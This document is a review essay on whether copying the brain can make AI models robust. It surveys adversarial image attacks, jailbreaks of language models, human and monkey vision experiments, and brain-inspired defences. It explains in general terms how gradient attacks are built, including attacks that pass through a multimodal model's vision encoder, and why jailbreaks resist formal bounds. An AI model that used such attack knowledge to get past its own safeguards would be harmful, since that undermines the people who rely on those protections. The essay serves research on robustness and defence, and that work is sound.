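# Biological inspiration as a route to robust frontier AI

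## Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and the proposal to borrow from the brain

A machine learning model is robust if it keeps working when its inputs are unusual or have been tampered with. Changes that a person would hardly notice can make image-recognition networks give wrong answers. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, in 2013 two groups of researchers independently found an effective method for making such changes. In The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault describes a network that correctly labels a photograph of his dog as a chihuahua, but labels the dog a microwave after faint, carefully chosen noise is added. People do not make this mistake, so some neuroscientists and AI researchers infer that engineers should look to the brain for a remedy.

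Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, are mostly large language models, which are networks trained on enormous quantities of text to write text in reply to instructions. Many are also multimodal, meaning they accept images, and sometimes sound or video, as well as words. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, and people who try to get round that training mainly use words. It is far from obvious that anything learned from eyes and visual cortex would help against such attempts.

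### How an attack on an image works

A digital colour image is a long list of brightness values, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), each usually a whole number from 0 to 255. A classifier is a function f that takes such a list x and returns a label. If y is the correct label, an adversarial example is an altered image x + δ that satisfies two conditions:

f(x + δ) ≠ y, and |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every brightness value i.

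The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any one brightness value. Research on small images most often sets it at 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. A value of 120 can then become any of the 17 whole numbers from 112 to 128, and the altered picture looks at most a little grainy to a person. The attacker needs only one altered version that the model misclassifies. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of tiny photographs in ten classes, measures 32 by 32 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, for a total of 3,072 values. With 17 options for each value, a single picture has roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions.

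Small random changes to a picture rarely produce an adversarial example, but a directed search does. During training, the loss measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer, and the gradient of the loss shows how to adjust the network's internal weights to reduce it. An attacker leaves the weights fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the picture so that the loss increases. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) therefore defines the adversarial example as the input with the highest loss among all those within distance ε of the original.

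These errors are striking because a person would still judge the image correctly, but the formula leaves that condition out and uses the budget as a crude substitute. In *Position*, a critique of the field, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic and ETH Zurich treat robustness within such a budget as necessary but not sufficient for full robustness.

### What the attacker knows, and how researchers keep score

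A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the system. In a white-box attack, as NIST defines it, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. Researchers assume this to test the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Keeping the system secret offers limited protection, because recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and an example built against one network often fools another.

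Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker can alter each one within the perturbation budget, ε. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, an ordinary network scores 94.78% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 0.0% under attack at ε = 8/255. As of April 2026, the best entry scores 93.68% on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack, so it still misclassifies about one attacked image in four.

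Any measured accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because a stronger attack could lower it. Defences have a poor record against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence under test. NIST cites one team that broke 13 published defences this way. On RobustBench, attacks stronger than the standard battery lowered one entry's accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10% and another's from 18.50% to 7.40%. Two defences that appeared at leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 score below 0.3% on the benchmark.

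Gradient masking is a common reason for inflated robustness scores. A defence hides the gradients that attacks follow to find errors, so weak attacks fail even though the errors remain. This can happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read marked ballots, traced zero gradients to the limits of floating-point arithmetic in models that had become completely confident in their answers. Brain-inspired defences deserve particular suspicion because noise and hard thresholds, both common in real neurons, can disrupt gradients without removing errors.

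Adversarial training is the defence that any alternative has to outperform. At each step the developer attacks the current model, pairs the resulting images with their correct labels, and updates the weights to lower the loss on those images instead of the clean ones. Training is slow because every step includes an attack, and it reduces accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared adversarially trained models with undefended models of exactly the same architecture. On clean images, the adversarially trained models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs where the usual budget is 4/255.

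### Jailbreaks, and where images enter a language model

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training was meant to make it refuse. As with an adversarial example, someone has searched for an input on which the model misbehaves, but most of the formal framework for adversarial examples does not apply to jailbreaks.

Research on adversarial images limits how much an attacker may change a picture, because the right label depends on the picture and replacing a cat with a dog is not an attack. This limit is written as ε. A forbidden answer is forbidden whatever the prompt, so an attacker trying to jailbreak a language model can write anything at any length, and Rando and colleagues find no meaningful bound that could serve as ε. Jailbreaks are also harder to score. A wrong label is easy to count, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and researchers commonly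 leave the judgement to another language model, which makes its own mistakes. Finding attacks by automated search is harder too, because words can't be adjusted by small amounts as pixels can, so gradients are a poor guide. The strongest attacks on language models still tend to come from people rather than from automated optimisation.

Adversarial examples and jailbreaks also differ in a way that matters a good deal for any argument from biology. The definition of an adversarial example includes a human observer who identifies the altered picture correctly, while the definition of a jailbreak includes no such observer. Many jailbreaks may be perfectly legible to a human reader, in which case the failure is not in perception.

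Multimodal models reintroduce the older problem of adversarial images. In a common design, a vision encoder cuts an image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises its content. A connecting layer converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model then processes the image and text together as one sequence. Pixel brightness, unlike text, varies almost continuously, so an attacker with white-box access can follow the gradient from the model's written output back through all three parts to the pixels. It is unsettled whether adding images makes these systems weaker or stronger overall. NIST cites studies in which combining images and text gave some resilience, and others in which attacks on both at once succeeded.

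### What "biological inspiration" covers

People use "biological inspiration" to describe at least three activities that have little in common as engineering, and a good result for one is almost no evidence about the others.

Engineers can borrow from the brain by copying one of its circuits. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a long roadmap for applying neuroscience to AI safety, gives the example of a network whose first stage imitates the macaque's primary visual cortex, the area where cortical processing of sight begins. The rest of the network is conventional. The difficulty is knowing what to copy, and Mineault and colleagues admit that it is very hard to forecast which properties of the brain are critical.

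Training on brain or behavioural data avoids that difficulty, at least in principle, because nobody has to understand the mechanism. In neural-data regularization, the developer shows the same pictures to an animal and a network, and adds a penalty to the training loss when the network's internal activity differs from the recording of the animal's neural activity. One experiment listed in the roadmap used the responses of about 8,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex to some 5,100 greyscale photographs. Human judgements, such as which pictures look alike, can replace the recordings.

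The loosest sense of biological inspiration is borrowing a general principle or a method of analysis. The roadmap also has examples of this, such as a training curriculum modelled on evolution and the use of neuroscientists' tools to analyse what happens inside an artificial network. The term "brain-inspired defence" is best kept for copied circuits and training on brain recordings. When a method takes only a principle from biology, evidence that the brain is robust lends it very little support, so it has to be judged on its own test results.

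### The case for the proposal, and the sceptics' short answer

Advocates of borrowing from the brain argue that robust perception must be achievable because humans and animals have it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences by some of the field's strictest examiners, calls the gap between humans and machines "astonishingly large". An attacker can often reduce a network with better-than-human accuracy to random guessing, far below the level of even the most uninformed person. According to a footnote, people do seem vulnerable to some adversarial examples when they have very little time to look.

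Mineault and colleagues build on this with an account of where the errors come from. Pictures contain many statistical regularities that predict the right label. Some hold up when conditions change, but far more are fragile. Training rewards a network for using whatever predicts well on ordinary pictures, so the network learns fragile regularities along with sound ones. They argue that evolution, a vast search in real environments, selected for brains that rely on the sound ones. Adversarial examples are also a human-centred problem by definition, which makes the human visual system a natural place to look for a solution. More data and computation help, they say, but far less than one might hope, so scale alone does not seem to be closing the gap.

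The roadmap proposes copying only selected human properties, such as robust perception, and it discusses whether humans are safe at all, mentioning war and bias. Only two of its eight proposals explicitly target robustness, namely reverse-engineering sensory systems and training AI on brain data. After reviewing the experiments on brain data and running new simulations, it concludes that the direct path from neural data to robust networks is "rather narrow". It also criticizes most studies for comparing brain-trained networks with undefended networks instead of adversarially trained ones. It considers it more promising to understand how the brain forms robust representations and design new algorithms from that.

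A more ambitious version of the argument treats vision as a test case for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human intentions and values. Engineers who train a classifier on labelled photographs are trying to teach it a skill that people have but cannot spell out. The classifier performs very well on average, but it has failures that almost never turn up by chance and that an attacker can find at will. Human values are also hard to spell out, and developers convey them to machines by similarly rough methods, so similar hidden failures seem likely. Vision is a more constrained problem with agreed benchmarks, so if researchers cannot fix these failures there, they have little reason to expect success with values. This is a reasonable warning, but it supports a research plan only if a technique that fixes vision would also work, or at least suggest what would work, in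 systems whose failures are about conduct.

Sceptics of borrowing from the brain can draw on an argument by Rando and colleagues, although their paper is not about brains and does not apply the argument this way. They argue that a decade of research has left even the "toy" problem of small pixel changes largely unsolved, and that language models pose problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate. On that view, a method brought over from vision would only partly solve the easier problem. They consider whether jailbreaks might be easier to prevent because certain outputs are never acceptable in any context, but answer that the same dangerous knowledge can take too many forms for this to simplify the problem much. They still recommend work on small, well-defined problems, and say that without progress on those there is little hope for the fuzzier ones. They therefore agree with the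 proving-ground camp that clean problems should come first, but disagree with it over whether methods that work on images would carry over to language models.

### The four claims

For the proposal to help frontier models, four things have to be true:

1. Human and animal perception is robust, under conditions comparable to those that defeat machines.
2. Copying something from biology makes artificial vision more robust, and the gain survives adaptive attacks and adds something to what adversarial training already provides.
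3. The gain transfers from image classifiers to multimodal models, and from there to text.
4. The method is affordable at the scale of a frontier model, in computation and in lost ordinary performance.

The existence proof bears only on the first claim. It shows that some physical system manages the task, but not whether anyone can identify the mechanism or build it into a network. The third claim can also fail in part, since a defence that protects the vision encoder but does nothing for text would still close off one route for attacking a multimodal model. The following sections examine the claims in this order.

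## How robust human and primate vision is

Faint noise that can make a network mistake a chihuahua for a microwave doesn't fool people, but the attacker designed that noise to fool the network. A fair comparison would use noise computed to fool the person. Since 2018, several teams have tried to get closer to that, first with human volunteers and later with monkeys.

Their experiments measure perturbations in two ways. Some limit the change to each brightness value, as the standard benchmarks do. Others limit the length of the whole change, which mathematicians call its ℓ2 norm:

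‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), with brightness running from 0 to 1.

An ℓ2 budget lets the attacker change a few values a lot or many values slightly. A 224-by-224-pixel photograph, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 values. Shifting all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 12, and a shift of 4/255 gives about 6.

### People with a fraction of a second to look

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, asked whether attacks that transfer between networks also transfer to the human brain. To make this more likely, they computed perturbations against ten networks together. They gave each network an extra first layer that blurred the picture away from the centre of gaze, as the eye does. Then 38 people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns,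 and had to choose between two answers, such as cat or dog.

The perturbations were large, at 32 brightness steps out of 255. People could see them, but someone with time to look would still have identified the cat correctly.

Participants made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on clean ones. Any noise might have that effect, so the team also added each perturbation upside down, which keeps the noise the same but breaks its alignment with the picture. In the cat-and-dog task, 29 of 35 participants were less accurate on adversarial pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on them than on the upside-down control. In another condition, with a slightly larger perturbation budget of 40, neither available answer was correct. For example, participants might have to choose between cat and dog for a picture of an aeroplane that the team had altered towards "dog". They picked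 the targeted class more often than chance in all three pairs of classes, so the noise pushed their answers in a particular direction as well as degrading the picture.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report an experiment of the same design in which the adversarial pictures raised the error rate by a modest 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. When they removed the time limit from the cat-and-dog task, people made errors on 13.5% of adversarial pictures and 8.9% of controls. They concede that some of the effect may come from noise covering useful parts of the picture.

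### Smaller perturbations and no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then cut the perturbations to between 2 and 16 brightness steps, the range that machine learning research uses, and changed the question. In one version, participants looked for as long as they liked at two nearly identical copies of one photograph. The team had perturbed one copy towards a class such as cat and the other towards a class such as truck. The photograph itself showed neither, so its content could not determine the answer. In some blocks participants chose the copy that looked more like a cat, and in others the copy that looked more like a truck. Their answers changed with the question, so they were not just choosing whichever copy looked more distorted.

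About 390 people took part in each of three variants, and in all three their choices leaned the same way as the networks'. With changes of only 2 steps, people chose the predicted copy on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the paper's authors, puts the bias at 2 to 3% and treats it as a warning that people may be open to targeted manipulation.

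A figure of 52% is limited support for that conclusion. The effect is statistically solid, and it is surprising that people respond to such small changes at all. But participants made relatively few errors when they had to name a single altered picture, even at 16 steps. The signal that fools networks evidently affects human vision only very slightly.

An older dispute concerns whether people and machines interpret adversarial images alike. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can anticipate the labels machines give to such images, including some that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attributed much of this success to educated guessing from superficial features such as colour, and found that agreement between people and machines fell to near chance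 once they controlled for the choice of images and answers. The dispute hardly affects the existence proof, because working out what a machine would call a picture is different from being misled by it.

### Using robust networks as guides

Ordinary networks may be poor guides to human weaknesses. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, computed their perturbations on adversarially trained networks instead. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds with no masking pattern after it, and asked which of nine kinds of animal it contained.

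At an ℓ2 budget of 30, people no longer named the original animal in about 90% of their answers. When the perturbation targeted a particular animal, people named that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations from an ordinary network had very little effect at the same budget, and blending in a random photograph of the target animal had no effect. The disruption was about the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

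How much these results show depends largely on whether an ℓ2 change of 30 is small. Gaziv and colleagues think it is, because random noise of that size does not disrupt people's perception and two ImageNet photographs typically lie about 130 apart. But spread evenly, a change of 30 shifts every value in the picture by about 20 brightness steps, and it is roughly five times the largest ℓ2 change that the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, cites an argument that ℓ2 budgets above 19 no longer track whether two pictures mean the same thing. Above 20, an attacker can fool people without a model by pasting in the target object.

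It is also hard to define a mistake here. If most people who look at an altered picture of a dog see a bird, the picture arguably now shows a bird, and nobody has made a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues could avoid this problem because they judged hurried viewers' answers against those of unhurried viewers. There is no similar standard for judging unhurried viewers, and Elsayed and colleagues expected future work to run into this difficulty.

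The comparison between people and networks is more informative than the 90% figure. Gaziv and colleagues tested a second robust network, trained separately from the one used to design the perturbations, on the same pictures as the human participants. People typically needed a perturbation about twice as large to be affected to the same degree. This is a real advantage, but a much smaller one than the contrast between people and ordinary networks suggests. The true factor could be smaller still, since the perturbations were designed using a network and no human data.

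### Attacking neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

Guo and colleagues studied neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. These neurons respond to complex things such as faces, hands and particular animals, and together they carry enough information to identify what is in view. IT is therefore a rough counterpart of the last layer of a classifier before its decision.

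The difficulty is that the strongest attacks need gradients, and a monkey has none to offer. So the team built a stand-in network, attacked that, and used the monkey's responses to correct it. The procedure ran over six days:

1. They took an adversarially trained network and attached 21 outputs, one for each recording site in the monkey's IT. A site here is an electrode that picks up a few neighbouring neurons.
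2. For each site, they used the stand-in's gradients to find the small change to a photograph that would most raise or lower that site's predicted activity.
3. They showed the monkey clean and altered photographs for 100 milliseconds each, in sessions of about five hours, and counted the electrical spikes at each site between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared.
4. They retrained the stand-in on these responses and started again the next day with new photographs.

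The attacks became more effective as the stand-in improved. At the smallest budget, an ℓ2 length of 1, they changed neural activity 2.7 times as much on the sixth day as on the second.

To compare neurons with the units of an artificial network, Guo and colleagues needed a measure without units of its own. If r(x) is a site's response to picture x, its sensitivity at budget ε is

s(ε) = average over pictures of [ the largest |r(x) − r(x + δ)| with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε ] ÷ σ,

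where σ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to ordinary photographs. A value of 1 means that the attack moves the response about as much as a switch between ordinary pictures normally does. The same formula works for a unit in a network.

Attacks moved the responses of units in an ordinary network by more than ten times their normal variation. The monkey's neural sites were about ten times less sensitive, which fits the common view that biology is robust. But units in two networks adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 3 were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's sites.

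The comparison favoured the neurons, which strengthens the result. Guo and colleagues attacked the artificial units with full knowledge of the network and kept the best of 100 attempts. They attacked the neurons through an imperfect stand-in, so a better stand-in could only have found larger responses. The measured figure is therefore a lower bound on the neurons' sensitivity, and the artificial units were already less sensitive than that bound.

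Each site responded strongly to some kinds of picture, called its preferred kinds here, and barely to others. A perturbation with an average length of 4.0 was enough to make a site respond to a picture of the second sort as if it were a preferred one. At length 10, the altered pictures produced an average of 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for the sites' preferred natural pictures. Yet the altered pictures usually did not come to look like the preferred ones. In a separate test, 50 people were asked whether two pictures were identical, and they did no better than chance at detecting changes of length 1.

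The experiment covers 21 sites and compares single units rather than whole systems, so it does not show that adversarially trained networks see as reliably as a monkey. A network whose individual units are fairly stable can still give wrong answers, because many small shifts can add up in the final decision. Adversarially trained networks often do give wrong answers under attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong ones whose accuracy on ImageNet pictures attacked at 4/255 ranges from 42% to 62%. The finding does undercut the hope that engineers would get robust networks by making artificial units behave more like IT neurons, because on this measure the artificial units have little left to gain from becoming more like them.

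### Why a monkey might see better than its neurons

Guo and colleagues call it an apparent paradox that primates seem to see reliably although their visual neurons are easily perturbed. Primate vision may only seem robust because nobody has attacked it properly, or something downstream of individual neurons may correct the error. They tested neither possibility, but earlier and later work bears on both.

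Pooling is the most natural candidate for the correction. Suppose the brain decides between dog and bird from a weighted sum over many neurons, D = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ. An attack aimed at one neuron changes that neuron's term a lot and the others haphazardly, so D may hardly move. IT contains roughly 10 million neurons, so such errors could average out. But this explains only why attacks on single neurons need not alter behaviour. An attacker who targets D itself will look for a change that shifts many neurons a little in the harmful direction, and ordinary networks are vulnerable to this kind of attack even though they also sum over a whole layer of units.

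The next experiment from the same laboratory suggests that small groups of neurons, at least, can be steered together. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) usually targeted about ten IT sites at a time in three macaques. They chose a pattern of activity in advance, such as more activity at one site and no change at the rest, and computed nearly imperceptible image perturbations to produce it. Activity typically moved 2.7 standard deviations in the chosen direction, about 2.6 times as far as it moved in other directions. The team acknowledges that ten sites are a tiny sample of millions of neurons, and did not test whether the monkeys' perception or behaviour changed.

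If perception stayed the same, many different states of inferior temporal (IT) cortex would correspond to the same percept, a possibility that Gaziv and colleagues raise. The neurons would then be sensitive mostly in directions that the rest of the brain ignores, and robustness would lie in how later areas read IT rather than in IT itself. This explanation is attractive, but so far it rests on how faint the changes to the pictures look to people.

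Time is another candidate, because the cortex has many feedback connections and they need time to act. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, found that for many hard pictures the identity of the object emerged in monkey IT only 150 to 200 milliseconds after the picture appeared. Networks without feedback explained less than 20% of the variation in the neurons' responses at that stage. Guo and colleagues stopped counting spikes at 170 milliseconds, so they may have missed much of a late correction. However, the hard pictures in Kar's experiment were not adversarial. And in the one experiment that varied viewing time with perturbations from robust networks, people with 800 milliseconds did about as badly against large perturbations as people with 100. Late processing may well still help against smaller perturbations,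 which barely affect people anyway.

People and monkeys shift their gaze several times a second, so the brain receives a series of different views where a network usually gets one. Gaziv and colleagues imitated these eye movements with the macaques by showing eight crops of a scene in a row, each for about 180 milliseconds. The perturbations worked about as well as under ordinary laboratory conditions. Averaging over several pictures made the intended effect stand out more, because the unwanted side effects differed from picture to picture and partly cancelled. A brain that averages over a second or two might therefore be easier to steer with such perturbations.

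The attacker had an advantage in this test because Gaziv and colleagues knew every crop beforehand and computed a separate perturbation for each. Their model predicted that a single fixed perturbation added to any picture would have no net effect. An attacker who alters a poster once, without knowing where people will look, has a harder job, but the experiment does not show how much harder.

Random variation in neural responses may also help make vision robust. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception (2021)* reports that adding such variation to artificial networks makes them less vulnerable but somewhat less accurate on clean inputs. This evidence comes from models, and no one has tested the effect of removing the variation from a brain.

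Researchers have partly tested eye movements in neurons and viewing time in people, and neither provided clear protection. Pooling remains plausible but largely untested. Guo and colleagues proposed the experiment that would help most. It would use an attack loop like theirs, but target what a person or monkey reports seeing and use each day's answers to create the next day's pictures.

### The dispute about access

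Nobody can compute gradients through a brain, so every attack on people described here has relied on transfer. The experimenters made images that fooled a network and hoped they would also fool people. An artificial defence tested only against transfer attacks, and not adaptive ones, would not count as secure.

An experiment by Reznik and colleagues suggests how much difference targeting can make. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two labels was right. On pictures made to target it, each of the four classifiers agreed with people about half the time, which is chance level. On pictures that targeted other classifiers, the four agreed with people 65% to 72% of the time. A classifier therefore seems much more humanlike when the pictures target other classifiers, and the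 pictures used in human experiments never target the people viewing them.

The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggested in 2015 that each biological visual system may have its own adversarial weaknesses, which stay hidden because experimenters can't easily target one individual. Reznik and colleagues say their data cannot settle this. On pictures made to target neither group, they found 81% agreement among people, compared with 67% between people and 17 other robust classifiers. Humans therefore keep their lead in a fairer comparison, although using human agreement as the measure favors them.

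Experimenters might struggle to attack a person directly by trial and error, because a person gives only one button press per picture, sometimes carelessly, and remembers earlier versions of the picture. The number of trials is not obviously an obstacle, since some of Elsayed's participants completed 950, about as many as the queries a black-box attack on a network may need. Brain scans might eventually provide a richer signal. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes (2025)* uses existing scans to build models of the human brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes, and tests imperceptible image changes on those models. According to the paper, the effect of such changes on the brain areas themselves is unknown.

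Stanislav Fort, who has designed a brain-inspired defence for image classifiers, rejects this line of argument. He holds that, in general, no small change to a picture of a cat would make a person see a rocket, and that even full access to the brain would not reveal one. His reason is that an attack computed on one network tends to work on others, even very different ones, while people still see the cat. He takes this to indicate that machines share one way of seeing and that humans have a different, fundamentally better one.

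The pattern holds mainly for attacks computed on ordinary networks. When Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used adversarially trained networks to generate perturbations, the perturbations did carry over to people. A defender of Fort's view can fairly reply that a perturbation budget of 30 is not small. Veerabadran and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument that any classifier working on inputs with very many dimensions must have adversarial examples if it makes any mistakes under random noise or natural variation. People do make such mistakes, but the argument does not establish that their adversarial examples are as close to ordinary pictures as those for machines, so a weaker version of Fort's claim could still hold.

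Whether a small perturbation can fool people also depends on the picture. Anyone sorting pictures into cats and dogs will find some borderline, and a tiny change can alter how they classify those. Elsayed and colleagues show a cat that already looked rather like a dog, and a perturbation of 8 brightness steps made it look more like one, even on a long look. Fort's claim therefore has to be about typical pictures. For those, the evidence so far supports him, since people given time still name pictures correctly at up to 16 steps. But that evidence comes from transfer attacks and is too weak to support his stronger claim that there are no small perturbations that would fool people.

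### What the existence proof establishes

Elsayed and colleagues write that if we knew conclusively that the brain resists a certain class of adversarial examples, this would prove that a mechanism for resisting them exists, and machine learning could look for a similar one. If the brain can be fooled, they suggest, researchers should perhaps put less effort into robust models and more into systems that stay secure even when some of their parts are not robust.

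The first condition is close to being met for one class of attack. People resist small perturbations computed on ordinary networks while recognising ordinary pictures very well, so a physical system can combine good everyday vision with resistance to those attacks. The condition is not met for perturbations designed against the viewer, because nobody has managed to run the test. The experiments also tested only vision, so they don't address the fact that people can be talked into all sorts of things.

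Even where the proof holds, it doesn't explain why people respond so weakly. Veerabadran and colleagues list four possible reasons: people learn from far richer experience than a set of labelled photographs, they use vision for many purposes besides naming things, they represent scenes as objects in three dimensions, and their visual cortex has extensive feedback. For each, the paper cites artificial networks that became more robust when engineers made them more like people in that respect. Of the four, only feedback is plainly a circuit to copy. If richer experience accounted for most of people's robustness, the lesson from biology would be to collect better training data, which developers of large models are already doing.

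Resemblance to the brain's wiring does not seem to explain why people and machines respond to the same image perturbations. Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from convolutional networks, whose design was inspired by the visual cortex, with perturbations from self-attention networks, whose design comes from language processing. Both kinds influenced people's choices. When the two were compared directly, people more often chose the self-attention network's pictures as the better example of the target class, perhaps because that network relies more on shape.

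An unbiological method can produce a good match with biology. Adversarial training lowered the sensitivity of artificial units to the level of IT neurons, and it produced the networks that best predict which changes will mislead people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo say they do not claim that human vision becomes robust this way.

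## Defences that copy parts of the visual system

Adversarial training already does well without biology, so a copied mechanism has to match it more efficiently or add to it. Researchers have copied features from most stages of early vision, from the uneven sharpness of the retina to the noisy neurons of the cortex, and they usually report a gain. They test these defences on image classifiers, so the results are at best indirect evidence about frontier models. How much weight a result deserves depends on what the team compared its defence with and how hard it attacked that defence.

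### A simulated visual cortex at the front of a network

In 2020, Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced VOneNet, probably the best-known copied circuit, in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*. For 30 existing networks, they first measured how well the network's internal activity predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque primary visual cortex (V1), and how accurate the network remained under very small attacks. The two measures had a correlation of 0.85, so the researchers built a match to V1 into VOneNet by hand.

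In a VOneNet, a fixed front end takes the place of the first block of an ordinary convolutional network. A picture passes through three stages:

1. Gabor filters scan the picture. Each is a small striped pattern that responds to edges of one orientation and width. The team drew the orientations, widths and sizes from published measurements of V1 neurons and did not let training change them.
2. Half of the 512 channels imitate simple cells, which pass on positive responses and block negative ones. The other half imitate complex cells, which combine two filters a quarter of a cycle apart and so respond to a stripe wherever exactly it falls.
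3. The front end adds random noise to imitate the variability of real neurons. If r is a unit's response, the front end passes on r + √r · z, where z is a fresh random draw from the standard normal distribution. The variance of the noise then equals the response, as it roughly does in V1.

The rest of the network trains on labelled photographs in the usual way, with the noise always on.

Dapello and colleagues scaled the front end so that the mean response is 0.324 spikes, a V1 neuron's typical count in 25 milliseconds. At that level the noise has a standard deviation of √0.324, or about 0.57, which is larger than the mean response. Later layers can't rely on any single unit and have to use patterns across many of them. This is presumably why small perturbations do less damage, though nobody has shown that it is the reason. NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2020, but in the published reviews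 one reviewer remained "somewhat skeptical" and found no clear explanation of why the front end should help.

### Sharp at the centre, coarse around it

Two recent defences imitate the sharp centre of human vision and the eye movements that shift it. An attacker's perturbation usually covers the whole picture, so a system that processes only a few regions in detail might discard much of the perturbation. Ensembles that process one picture at many resolutions use a related idea.

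*SAFER-AiD* (Liu, Ts'o and colleagues, 2025; presented at the computer vision conference WACV in 2026) cleans up a picture before passing it to an unmodified classifier. The system divides the picture into 16 squares. In each glimpse it keeps every pixel of one square and a random 6% of the pixels elsewhere. A reconstruction network, trained only on clean pictures, fills in the gaps and refines the result with every glimpse. Another network picks the next square. The team trained it by trial and error, rewarding it when the classifier gave the right label confidently. After three glimpses, which together use roughly a third of the original pixels, the system sends the reconstruction to the classifier.

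*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) builds the idea into the network itself. A vision transformer is a self-attention network that treats a picture as a set of patches. The paper's Foveated Dynamic Transformer (FDT) first mixes information from the surrounding patches into each patch at three scales, so that each has coarse context as well as its own detail. In every block of layers, a small module then decides whether to process each patch. The main version processes about half the patches in a block and passes the others on unchanged.

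FDT borrows a principle from the visual system without copying its circuitry, and Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a faithful model of vision. It does not blur the image away from a centre or take a series of glances.

### Penalties that smooth a network's responses

For a picture with n brightness values, the most that an attacker with budget ε can raise the loss L is approximately

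ε × ( |∂L/∂x₁| + |∂L/∂x₂| + … + |∂L/∂xₙ| ),

where each term measures how steeply the loss changes with one brightness value. A developer can add a penalty on these slopes to the training loss. The approximation holds only while the loss rises in a nearly straight line, so gentle slopes at the original picture guarantee little at the edge of a large budget.

LGN-Aware Regularisation (LGN-AR) is a biological version of this penalty. The lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN) relays signals from the retina to the cortex. *Perceptual Regularization from Human Visual System Models Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Bansal and Kancharla, 2025) uses a computational model of the LGN to push the network's gradients towards the structurally important parts of a picture. A second term encourages stable answers under natural variation. Both terms apply only during training.

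*Exploring Biologically Inspired Mechanisms of Adversarial Robustness* (Holzhausen, Merlid and colleagues, 2024) examines how the smoothness of a network's internal code relates to its robustness. In recordings from mouse visual cortex, a few patterns of joint activity account for most of the variation, and the variance of the nth pattern falls roughly as n^(−α), a power law. Some researchers think this gradual decline strikes a good balance, because a faster decline would lose detail and a slower one could let two nearly identical pictures produce very different activity. Holzhausen and colleagues show that a network can arrive at such a code through a simple local rule in which units compete to respond. They also penalise a network's weights, slopes and variance pattern directly to study this relationship. They present the work as a foundation for research into mechanisms, and it is too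 early to consider it a proven defence.

### The reported results

The table gives robust accuracy, except in the VOneNet row from Dapello and colleagues, which gives the percentage-point gain averaged over attacks and ordinary image corruptions such as blur. In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2022) retested the VOneNet front end at the usual budget.

| Mechanism | Dataset | Budget (ε) | Result | Compared with | Adaptive attack? |
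|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 front end with noise (Dapello and colleagues) | ImageNet | 1/1020 and 1/255, plus other norms | 18 points higher | Undefended network (3 points above the best other defence) | Yes, with gradients averaged over the noise |
| V1 front end with noise (Su and Kempe) | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 9.5% | Adversarial training, 31.5% | Yes, adjusted for the noise |
| Glimpses and reconstruction (Liu and colleagues) | ImageNet | 4/255 | 40.4% | Fast adversarial training, 30.8% | No, the attack bypassed the choice of glimpses |
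| Patch selection (Akkaya and colleagues) | ImageNet-100 | Mostly 8/255 | 33.3%, averaged over 12 attacks and random noise | Undefended transformer, 26.3% | No, standard attacks on a network with hard yes-or-no choices |
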